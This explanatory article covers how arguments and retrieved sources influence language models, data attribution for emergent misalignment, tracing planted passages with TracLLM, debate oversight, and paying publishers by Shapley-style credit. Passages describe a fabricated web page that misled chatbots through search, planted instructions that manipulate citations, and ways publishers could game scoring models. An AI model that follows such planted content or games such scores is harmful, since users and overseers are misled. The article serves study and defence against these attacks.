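In one of their experiments, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates of 51% to 68%, though only one result was statistically significant by itself. Since nothing else differed, the legal content must have had some effect, but a small one.

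### The same arguments, read by people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) examines whether the arguments that persuade models also persuade people. It uses replies from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li collected 3,016 pairs of replies in which one had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. They told eight models to role-play as the poster and decide whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

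The models gave the wrong answer for 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other much more than with the posters.

Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Models also seemed less responsive to emotion. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of people and persuaded models 24% of the time, but only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind. Most combinations that included signals of credibility, such as personal expertise, worked better on models than on people. These are all correlations, because nobody changed the replies to add or remove a feature.

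The experiment also didn't measure whether the models' own answers changed. Chen and colleagues asked the models for a judgment about persuasion, which is close to the kind of question that Wan and colleagues found uninformative. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Every model became harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

People are not a very consistent standard either. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two submissions for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, but neither graduate did.

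### One invented web page

In a test outside the laboratory in February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account.

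Landymore explains in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that the chatbots searched the web for something their training data didn't cover. The page therefore influenced their answers through search, not training, despite Schneier's title. Because the championship was invented, the chatbots could find almost nothing else about it. This made the case a natural experiment with a single source, and their answers could be attributed almost entirely to the page.

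That soon changed. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that a Business Insider journalist published a rival page with a different winner, but it failed to displace the first. Germain thinks it failed mainly because other pages now repeated the original claim, including a BBC article that called it false. By then, deleting the original page might have changed little, for the same reason that deleting one of two reports about the cracks changes little.

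Some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added that it was not satire, and they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. The test had no unedited copy of the page for comparison and no count of repeated runs, so it can't show how much the added sentence mattered. It also doesn't show why Claude wasn't fooled. Claude may have rejected the page, or its search may never have found it.

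### Which influences are legitimate

A score shows how much an argument moved the model, but not whether it should have. The model's conclusion should never depend on the order of the arguments or on a second copy of the same report. Other features are harder to classify. A named expert can be good evidence, and it is sensible to look for relevance, but a statement that a text is relevant adds no evidence. Scientific references had little effect on the models, which Wan and colleagues contrast with how people judge credibility. But a language model had added those references, and the models being tested could not check them, so ignoring them may have been the better response.

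When a question has a right answer, we can test whether arguments for that answer persuade a model more often than arguments for a wrong one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) used the same techniques, such as logical arguments and appeals to authority, to correct models that had answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and to mislead models that had answered correctly. After three rounds on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, GPT-4o had accepted 85% of the corrections and 51% of the false claims. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, accepted corrections equally often but accepted 68% of the false claims. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% of the corrections and 97% of the false claims. The gap between the two rates only roughly measures a model's judgment, because the corrections were tested on questions it had answered wrongly and the false claims on questions it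 had answered correctly.

This test also shows why resistance is a poor goal by itself. A model that never changed its answer would reject corrections as well as false claims. Tan and colleagues therefore trained Llama on examples of both accepting corrections and rejecting false claims. On safety questions, its accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4% to 77%.

Contested questions offer no such check. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say how open-minded a model should be, and warn that open-mindedness also makes a model easier to manipulate. Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who can change position but does not simply side with the better advocate. They suggest that persuasion is easier to defend when an advocate raises a point the judge had missed than when the advocate makes the same point more fluently. They see the question of how much advantage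 a skilled advocate should have as political.

In the hot-dog case, relying on the only available source was not unreasonable, but a careful answer would have added that the only evidence for the ranking came from the person at the top of it. An auditor can test for this by changing only the author's name and checking whether the model is more cautious when authors praise themselves. Google has tried to discourage people from writing such pages, and its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to Southern (2026), *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

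### When the AI is the persuader

An auditor can run a model a thousand times on slightly different prompts, but a person who has heard an argument can't be tested again as if they hadn't. Researchers therefore randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive AI and others to talk to an AI about something else. The average difference in belief between the two groups afterwards estimates the effect of the whole conversation.

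In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a statement with GPT-5 moved further towards the side it argued for than people who discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This was true of set topics, decisions participants faced in their own lives, and spoken conversations. But some groups took part at different times, so the comparison was not fully randomized. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people, or changed beliefs for weeks.

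If we measure only the effect of a whole conversation, we can't tell which claims caused it. A 20-point change in someone's belief could come from one strong fact or from ten weak ones.

To see when people's beliefs changed, Moore and colleagues asked them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5 and after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then moved part of the way back. Comparing only the ratings from before and after the conversation would miss this pattern.

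Belief tracing shows when a belief changed, but not which argument changed it. Suppose a resident's support for closing the bridge goes from 30 to 50 after the first message and stays there after the second. The second message might be weak, or it might repeat something the first had already established. The first message might have worked only because of something the resident had just told the chatbot. Moore and colleagues add that repeated questions can change how people respond.

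They also used a model to label each message for its use of logic, emotion and authority. People changed their minds less in conversations with more appeals to authority, among 32 of their participants and in 750 debates from an earlier study. But GPT-5's messages depended on what people wrote, so it may have appealed to authority more often when someone was already resisting. On ChangeMyView, replies that added signals of credibility to other appeals persuaded more people. Neither result shows what would happen if an AI stopped appealing to authority.

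### Crediting a single claim

To measure what one claim does, the researcher has to decide at random who hears it.

| Design | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Assign people at random to a persuasive or an unrelated conversation | The effect of the whole conversation |
| Ask for beliefs after every message | When beliefs moved |
| Label the messages and compare outcomes | Correlation only |
| Include or omit a claim at random in a written message | The effect of that claim in that text |
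| Include or withhold a claim at random in a live conversation | The effect of raising it at that point, including its effect on what follows |

A researcher can toss a coin to decide whether to include each claim in a written message, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for the sentences in a prompt. The average belief of people who read a claim, minus that of people who didn't, estimates the claim's Banzhaf value. Each person reads only one version, so the estimate describes the group and not any one reader.

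In a live conversation, the AI could draft two replies at a chosen point, one with the claim about the hospital and one without, and software could pick one at random to send. The researcher also has to decide whether the AI may mention the hospital later. Doing so could hide the claim's effect, as can happen when a debate continues after a deletion.

These experiments need a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two equal groups, each group needs about

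n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If people's final beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the claim moves them by 2, each group needs about 1,570 people. That is about 3,140 people in total to test one claim.

### Simulated audiences

A simulated person would avoid this problem, because a researcher could delete a claim and rerun the conversation as often as necessary. Moore and colleagues built one using a small network of related beliefs for each topic. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, which raise or lower the probabilities in the network. The model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

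One test compared the belief network with ordinary language models told to play a person, using a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. The ordinary models' agreement with the statement changed more after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition alone raised agreement from 3% to 92% on the statement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The belief network's agreement changed less after repetition than after real arguments.

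The persuaders' ranking also depended on the simulator. The repeating persuader ranked first or second out of six with the ordinary simulators, ahead of most of the leading language models, but last with the belief network. Scores for individual claims would have the same weakness, because they would also depend on the simulator.

The belief network's advantage is less clear when its predictions are compared with real people's beliefs. A language model judged its conversations to be about as human-like as real ones, but Moore and colleagues found that its average error in predicting participants' beliefs was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both ordinary simulators. Because the difference is so small, it makes sense to use simulated audiences to pick out promising claims, then test those claims on people.

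## Using the scores to oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems often start with a bad output and have to find what caused it, whereas an auditor can start with an argument and measure its effect. A developer may want to know which training examples made a model give harmful advice. After an attack on a chatbot, a security team may need to find the text that misled it. In a debate, the overseer may want to know whether a false claim decided the judge's verdict.

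### Training data behind bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also said that AI should enslave humans.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores can identify the training examples most responsible for a model's misaligned answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. A judge model then rated about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions as misaligned. They ranked the examples with influence functions, removed 20% of them, and retrained the model with 12 different random seeds.

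Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was informative, but removing the most influential examples didn't help much, probably because the remaining bad advice taught the same behaviour. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points lower.

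The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own.

### Probes and judge models

An influence function that starts from one bad answer can give high scores to examples that share only its wording or side topics. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and estimates how much each training example pushes the model in that direction. This worked better than ordinary influence functions on four datasets split evenly between good and bad examples.

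It was no faster, though, taking about 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. A simple probe, which only measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction, took one minute. The probe did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on a dataset of flawed mathematics solutions it sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied an unintended fault in the open model OLMo 2, which learned during preference training to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations for complying and refusing, and used it to rank 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than removing the same number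 chosen by a gradient method or a judge model. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly weakened the model's mathematical ability. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The probe did worse than both alternatives when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried.

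A judge model that simply reads the examples can do even better if the bad ones are easy to recognize. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed 6,000 documents in several ways and retrained:

| Method of choosing documents | Bad-advice documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
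|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |

Paulo and colleagues got a different result from a similar mixture of good and bad advice. A harmful-text classifier separated the two almost perfectly, but removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the examples the classifier chose. One likely reason for the difference is that Rosser and Lee removed enough documents to eliminate all the bad advice, so they only needed to recognize it. When fewer documents can be removed, it matters more which bad examples do the most damage.

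Reading training examples to find harmful ones also works less well when they look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a simplified gradient method to score all 939,343 examples in a general fine-tuning dataset, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak than models trained on data filtered by a judge model. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic stories, which few people would flag as dangerous.

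The same gradient scores are much less reliable for deciding whether a single example is at fault. Reddy and colleagues compared the scores of insecure code and closely matched secure code in two models that had become misaligned. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 87% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60% in a Qwen model.

### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

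Rosser and Lee also tried to remove ordinary chatbot habits from a version of OLMo 3 they had fine-tuned on 25,000 examples. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest for a habit was usually no better than removing random ones. The model kept telling people that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of the examples used such language. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data didn't make the model use bold less often. Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

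Most of these habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already learned the habits in earlier training and that fine-tuning brought them out. If so, someone who searches only the fine-tuning data will always find some top-ranked examples, but the main cause will be in the earlier training.

Searching the earlier data can also turn up documents that match a behaviour without causing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified directions inside four models that produce misaligned answers when artificially strengthened. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these directions most, and many were about villains, domination or manipulation. But fine-tuning on these documents, tidied up and paired with suitable questions,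 raised misalignment to at most 4.6%, and the model that reached this rate was often incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced a rate that reached 10.4%. Such documents may still matter in pretraining, where models see far more text in a different format.

### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. Removing one rollout changes the next update to the model, which then produces different rollouts to learn from. A score that covers only the next update can therefore be misleading. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found samples in a simulated moon landing task that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run.

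They developed an influence score that follows both effects. On two simulated robots, it had linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These are low for a test that covered only two rounds of training. Ignoring the effect on later rollouts made almost no difference, though it may in other settings. The influence scores were still useful for filtering. Across six tasks, training with the filtered data needed 43% fewer rollouts on average to match standard training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution to filter rollouts, but for language models.

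Explaining where a behaviour came from is harder. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving some early rollouts a bonus reward. In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving the rewarded rollouts out of training weakened the habit, while leaving out random ones had no effect, so the rewarded rollouts were a cause of the habit.

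Several attribution methods found the training steps with the rewarded rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts, the results could change if the same model generated a new set of responses. In one case the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The experiment used a single planted word and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so larger models may behave differently.

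### Before removing training data

If attribution misses the main cause, a developer may remove some data, see a small improvement and release a model that still misbehaves. If it wrongly identifies some data as the cause, the developer may discard useful data, unfairly blame whoever supplied it and try the wrong fix.

Before acting on a high score, the developer should retrain the model without the top-ranked examples, using several random seeds, and compare the results with those from removing random sets of the same size. The developer should use different test questions from those used to compute the scores, and check that removing the examples hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. In reinforcement learning, the scores should also outperform a ranking by gradient size and still work on fresh rollouts. Testing on a smaller model saves compute but gives weaker evidence, because models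 differ in which examples influence them most.

### Planted text in a long prompt

A chatbot that reads web pages can pick up instructions or false facts that someone planted there. After an incident, investigators may have the prompt and the bad answer but not know which of hundreds of passages caused it. TracLLM, a method from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, narrows down the suspects in stages:

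1. Choose how many suspects to return, K, and divide the passages into 2K groups.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the bad answer, for example with estimated Shapley values.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in two and repeat until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with ten groups of 20 and takes at most six rounds. If it estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders per round, it needs about 1,200 runs of the model. Scoring all 200 passages separately with 20 orders would take 4,000 runs.

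TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest contributions, such as the top 20%, because some passages help only in combination with others. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps a model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if another passage says Bob is taller than Charlie. In about half of the random orders, that other passage hasn't been added yet, which would lower the first passage's average if every order counted. TracLLM can also take the highest score from several methods. Both changes make important passages easier to find, but unlike Shapley values, the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

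In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the false passages that a known attack had planted. It also did better than leave-one-out and better than asking the model to cite its sources. A planted instruction can manipulate the citations a model gives.

At that rate, about one in nine planted passages would stay in the collection and could mislead the next user. The method also flags genuine passages, because it returns K passages whether or not anyone planted them. If K is 5 and an attacker planted one passage, at least four of the five flagged passages are genuine. Anyone who acts on the list without checking it could delete genuine documents or ban their authors.

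Investigators should therefore delete each suspect passage and any copies, rerun the model several times, and see whether the bad answer disappears. If it does, they know that the passage caused the answer, but not whether anyone intended it to. For example, Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. A high score for that joke would be correct, even though its author was not an attacker. To establish that there was an attack, investigators need to examine the passage's content and the records of who added it and when.

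### An AI judge in a debate

Some researchers hope to use debate to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and the judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

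People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer (51% before and 49% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. These two models had far fewer mistakes to correct than people did. The human results come from 507 judgments across five experiments, so each comparison uses far fewer.

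The study measured the effect of whole debates, but scores for individual arguments could show which speech turned a right verdict into a wrong one. An overseer could replace each of the six speeches in turn with irrelevant text of the same length and rerun the judge with the debaters in both orders. A person would then have to fact-check only the decisive speech. If the judge gives only verdicts, achieving a margin of error of 0.10 takes up to about 192 runs for each of the seven versions of the debate (the original and the six altered ones), or up to about 1,340 runs in total.

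Nobody seems to have shown that scoring individual arguments improves oversight. Carro and colleagues didn't score them, and Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals in their experiment but looked at average performance. The method would help most if wrong verdicts are usually caused by a single speech. If several speeches repeat the same false claim, each could score near zero.

If the overseer misses the false claim behind a verdict, the wrong answer stands. If the verdicts are also used to train the debaters, they learn that such claims win. Blaming a sound argument could overturn a correct verdict and teach the debaters to avoid good arguments. False claims and sound arguments can both score high, so the overseer should check a high-scoring claim against an independent source, correct it if it is false, and have the judge decide again.

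## Paying sources by their contribution to an answer

Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages for free because readers then clicked through to their sites, but fewer readers do that now. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy cites a 2025 study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as when it didn't. Some technology companies have started to pay publishers whose content they use in AI answers, but they don't all pay for the same thing.

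### What companies pay for now

Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Participating publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculated it. One executive called the scheme "quite black box".

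In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Google's Erickson describes a pilot with websites that make AI answers fresher and more accurate through grounding, which means basing the answer on retrieved text. The pilot therefore seems to cover retrieved text rather than training data. Google hasn't disclosed what counts as a significant contribution, whether it ever reruns the model without a source, or how it splits credit when two publishers have the same fact.

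Google pays about 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, writes that one publisher is on course to earn more than $1 million a year, while some smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Several small and mid-sized publishers put the payments at about 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

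Sites on subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values would both produce this pattern, because both give a source less credit when other sources contain the same facts. Counting citations would too, since a site with few rivals probably gets cited more often, so the pattern is little evidence of which formula Google uses.

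Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 20% of the web, began moving from payment per crawl to payment per use in July 2026. Under the old system, an AI company paid each time its software fetched a page, even if the page wasn't used in an answer. Cloudflare is now testing two arrangements, which Conroy calls an experiment. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. In the other, with You.com, AI agents can buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it. Cloudflare's announcement gives no prices for either.

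Neither arrangement measures whether a publisher's content shapes an AI answer, although The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare's new system pays publishers when it does. A page can appear in Ceramic's results without affecting the answer, and an agent can buy an article and ignore it. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites research on 548,000 pages in which ChatGPT's answers used only about 15% of the pages it retrieved.

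Pachal points out that uncited sources also shape answers, so paying only for cited pages would leave some contributors unpaid. It could also pay for documents the model didn't use, since the experiments with planted phrases suggest that models sometimes cite such documents.

### How MaxShapley divides the credit

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to pay sources by contribution without rerunning the model on many subsets. The method needs only the question, the sources and the finished answer:

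1. A language model splits the answer into key points and drops any that repeat each other.
2. It scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (complete support).
3. A set of sources is worth as much on a point as the best source in the set.
4. The method computes each source's Shapley value on each point, multiplies it by the point's weight and adds up the results.

If sᵢⱼ is source i's score on point j and wⱼ is the point's weight, the value function is

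v(S) = Σ over points j of wⱼ × (the largest sᵢⱼ among the sources i in S)

In Patel and colleagues' tests, all the key points in an answer had equal weight. One question asked which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a 1945 film. The answer's two key points were that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as the US Chief of Protocol. If one source fully supports the first point and another fully supports the second, each gets half the credit. In tests by Nematov and colleagues, scores based on the answer's probability gave much less credit to linking documents like the first source.

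Suppose three sources score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a single point, and together they are worth 0.9. All three sources score at least 0.2, so they split the first 0.2 equally and get 0.067 each. The two higher-scoring sources split the next 0.3 and get another 0.15 each. The best source alone gets the remaining 0.4. The shares are therefore 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, which sum to 0.9.

These are exact Shapley values. Take any small piece of the bar and add the sources in a random order. The first source that reaches the piece adds it to the total, and later ones add nothing. Each source that reaches it is equally likely to come first, so they share it equally. With m sources sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and s₀ = 0, the source in position r gets

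Σ from k = 1 to r of (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) / (m − k + 1)

A computer only has to sort the scores and go through them once, however many subsets there are.

### Accuracy and token cost

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. Two people had labelled which sources were relevant. The main measure compares the relevant sources with an equal number of top-ranked sources. It divides the number of sources that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. If two of the six sources are relevant, picking two at random scores about 0.24 on average.

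On a dataset of questions that need two facts, MaxShapley reached 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano as the scorer. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by having the model answer and grade every subset of sources. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

The rank correlation between MaxShapley and exact Shapley values was above 0.5 on two datasets and lower on the third, which consisted of messier web searches. Kernel SHAP needed four to nine times as many tokens to do equally well on this measure.

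MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did on two of the three datasets. One reason is that the exact values depend on a judge model's grades for whole answers, and those grades can differ widely for nearly identical answers, as in the Connie May Fowler example. But the comparison favours MaxShapley, because the labels mark relevance, which is close to what its model scores.

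The scores also have weaknesses that matter more when payments depend on them. In a trial on 30 questions, accuracy was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random, so Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before each call. They leave resistance to manipulation for future work. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a statement that a text was relevant made it more persuasive to models. A publisher could try the same trick on the scoring model.

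Patel and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed budget among sources in proportion to their scores, with the money coming from subscriptions or advertising, for example. A search company could instead show a publisher's adverts beside the answer, with a probability equal to the publisher's share. If each answer has a fixed budget, payments depend only on the proportions between scores. Scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 would pay the three sources the same amounts as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, even though an answer with the lower scores would have almost no support.

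### Paying for support or for dependence

MaxShapley uses a language model to judge how much each source supports the answer. It never tests what the model would have answered without a source, so its scores can differ a lot from how much the answer depended on that source.

Suppose the judge model in the bridge case writes that the city should close the bridge because its supports have cracks and repairs are overdue. The inspection report and the news article each fully support the point about the cracks, and only the maintenance log supports the point about repairs. If the two points have equal weight, MaxShapley gives the log 50% of the credit and the other two sources 25% each. The Shapley values from rerunning the model give the log 10% and the other two 45% each, because the log made little difference to the verdict. Weighting the points differently could narrow the gap, but someone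 would have to justify the weights.

A page that names Berlin as Germany's capital would get full credit from MaxShapley even if the model would have said Berlin without it. A company might reasonably object to paying for that. The publisher could reply that the page lets users check the answer, or that the model learned the fact from its site. Rerunning the model doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the payment is for. It makes sense to measure how well a source supports the answer if the aim is to reward publishers for making answers verifiable, but a company that wants to pay for what the answer would have lacked has to run the model without the source, at least for a sample of answers.

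### How copying pays

Suppose two publishers each publish the same fact on one page, and the fact is worth 0.60 to an answer. Under the Shapley value they get 0.30 each. The first publisher then posts a second copy on another page. If the search returns all three pages, each page gets 0.20, so the first publisher's total rises to 0.40 and its rival's falls to 0.20. With nine copies against one, the first publisher would get 0.54 and the rival 0.06.

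The answer is no better than before, and the company still pays 0.60 in total, so it has little financial reason to stop the copying. MaxShapley has the same problem, because sources with equal scores split the credit for a point equally.

Other rules respond differently:

| Rule | One copy each | After the first publisher adds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, by page | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
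| Banzhaf, by page | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.15 |
| Leave-one-out, by page | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley, by owner | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the first publisher gains nothing from its copy but still halves its rival's score. The scores then sum to 0.45, and if the company scales them up to divide the full 0.60, the payments are again 0.40 and 0.20. Under leave-one-out, neither publisher earns anything. This method also makes sabotage easy. If only one publisher has the fact, it earns 0.60, but once another copies it, both earn nothing.

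### Remedies and their costs

The company can group pages with the same content and treat them as one item, which gets 0.60. It then has to divide the 0.60 within the group, and an equal split by page would again let a publisher raise its share by posting more copies. Software can easily find word-for-word copies, but a publisher can have a language model reword each one. Looser matching would catch more reworded copies, but it would also group pages by reporters who established the same fact independently.

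Patel and colleagues suggest a variant that rewards such independent confirmation. Each further source for a point adds a fraction λ of what the first one added. With λ = 0.5, our two publishers would have a combined value of 0.90 and get 0.45 each. But copying would earn even more than before. If the first publisher added a second copy, its total would rise to 0.80 and its rival's would fall to 0.40. Patel and colleagues warn that a system may need to remove duplicates, group related sources or cap the reward before using this variant.

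*Scoring by owner.* If all of a publisher's pages count as one item, extra copies can't raise its Shapley score in our example. But the company has to know who owns each site, and a publisher can register a second one under another name. The rule even rewards hiding common ownership. Three separate owners of the same fact get 0.20 each, but if two of them merge, their combined score falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A forum with thousands of independent authors would also count as a single source.

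Neither remedy stops copies from crowding out other pages before anyone calculates a score. If the system retrieves only ten pages and most are one publisher's copies, the rival may not be among the sources.

*Paying the original first.* The company can count only the orders in which an original comes before its copies, as in the version of the bridge case that gave the newspaper nothing. The original then gets the full 0.60. This removes the reward for copying, but the company has to establish who published first, and publishers can change the dates on their pages. The company would also have to distinguish copies from later reports that repeated the work, or it would pay nothing for independent confirmation.

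### What an auditor would need

A publisher in Google's pilot can check little more than whether the payment arrived and how it compares with the displayed estimate. Taxes and payment thresholds can make the two amounts differ, according to Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026). The publisher can't see the answers for which Google paid it nothing, so it can't find missing payments.

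Ceramic gives its publishers more information, with reports that list the top queries that led to their content, the page and snippet that appeared, and the average position in the results. Payment by appearance is much easier to verify than payment by contribution, because an auditor with the complete logs could count appearances and multiply by the price.

To verify a payment based on contribution, an outside auditor would need:

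- a random sample of answers, drawn by the auditor, including answers that paid the publisher nothing
- the question, the answer and the full text of every retrieved source, in the order the model received them
- the scoring rule, its thresholds and weights, and the exact versions of the models that answered and scored
- the stored key points and scores, if the company uses a method like MaxShapley
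- the list of which sites belong to which owner, and which pages the company treated as copies
- the budget or price for each answer, and any deductions

With these records, the auditor can recalculate the payments and check whether the company followed its own rule. MaxShapley's calculation always gives the same result from the same scores. The scores need a separate check, in which people or another model rescore some of the sources. With a sample of about 385 answers, the auditor could estimate the share with a wrong payment to within five percentage points. That may be too few for a publisher that earns most of its money from a handful of answers, so the auditor should examine the largest payments separately.

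Even if the calculation is correct, the answers may not have depended on the sources the company paid for. To test whether they did, the auditor needs permission to rerun the original model with each owner's pages removed, and with suspected copies removed together.

Companies have some good reasons not to publish all this. Users' questions can be private, and the records would reveal what rival publishers earn. An auditor could avoid most of these problems by working under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only error rates. A regulator could also ask for the records. Abu-Fadel notes that the European Commission is already conducting an antitrust investigation into how Google compensates publishers for content in its AI services, and whether publishers can refuse such use without disappearing from ordinary search results.
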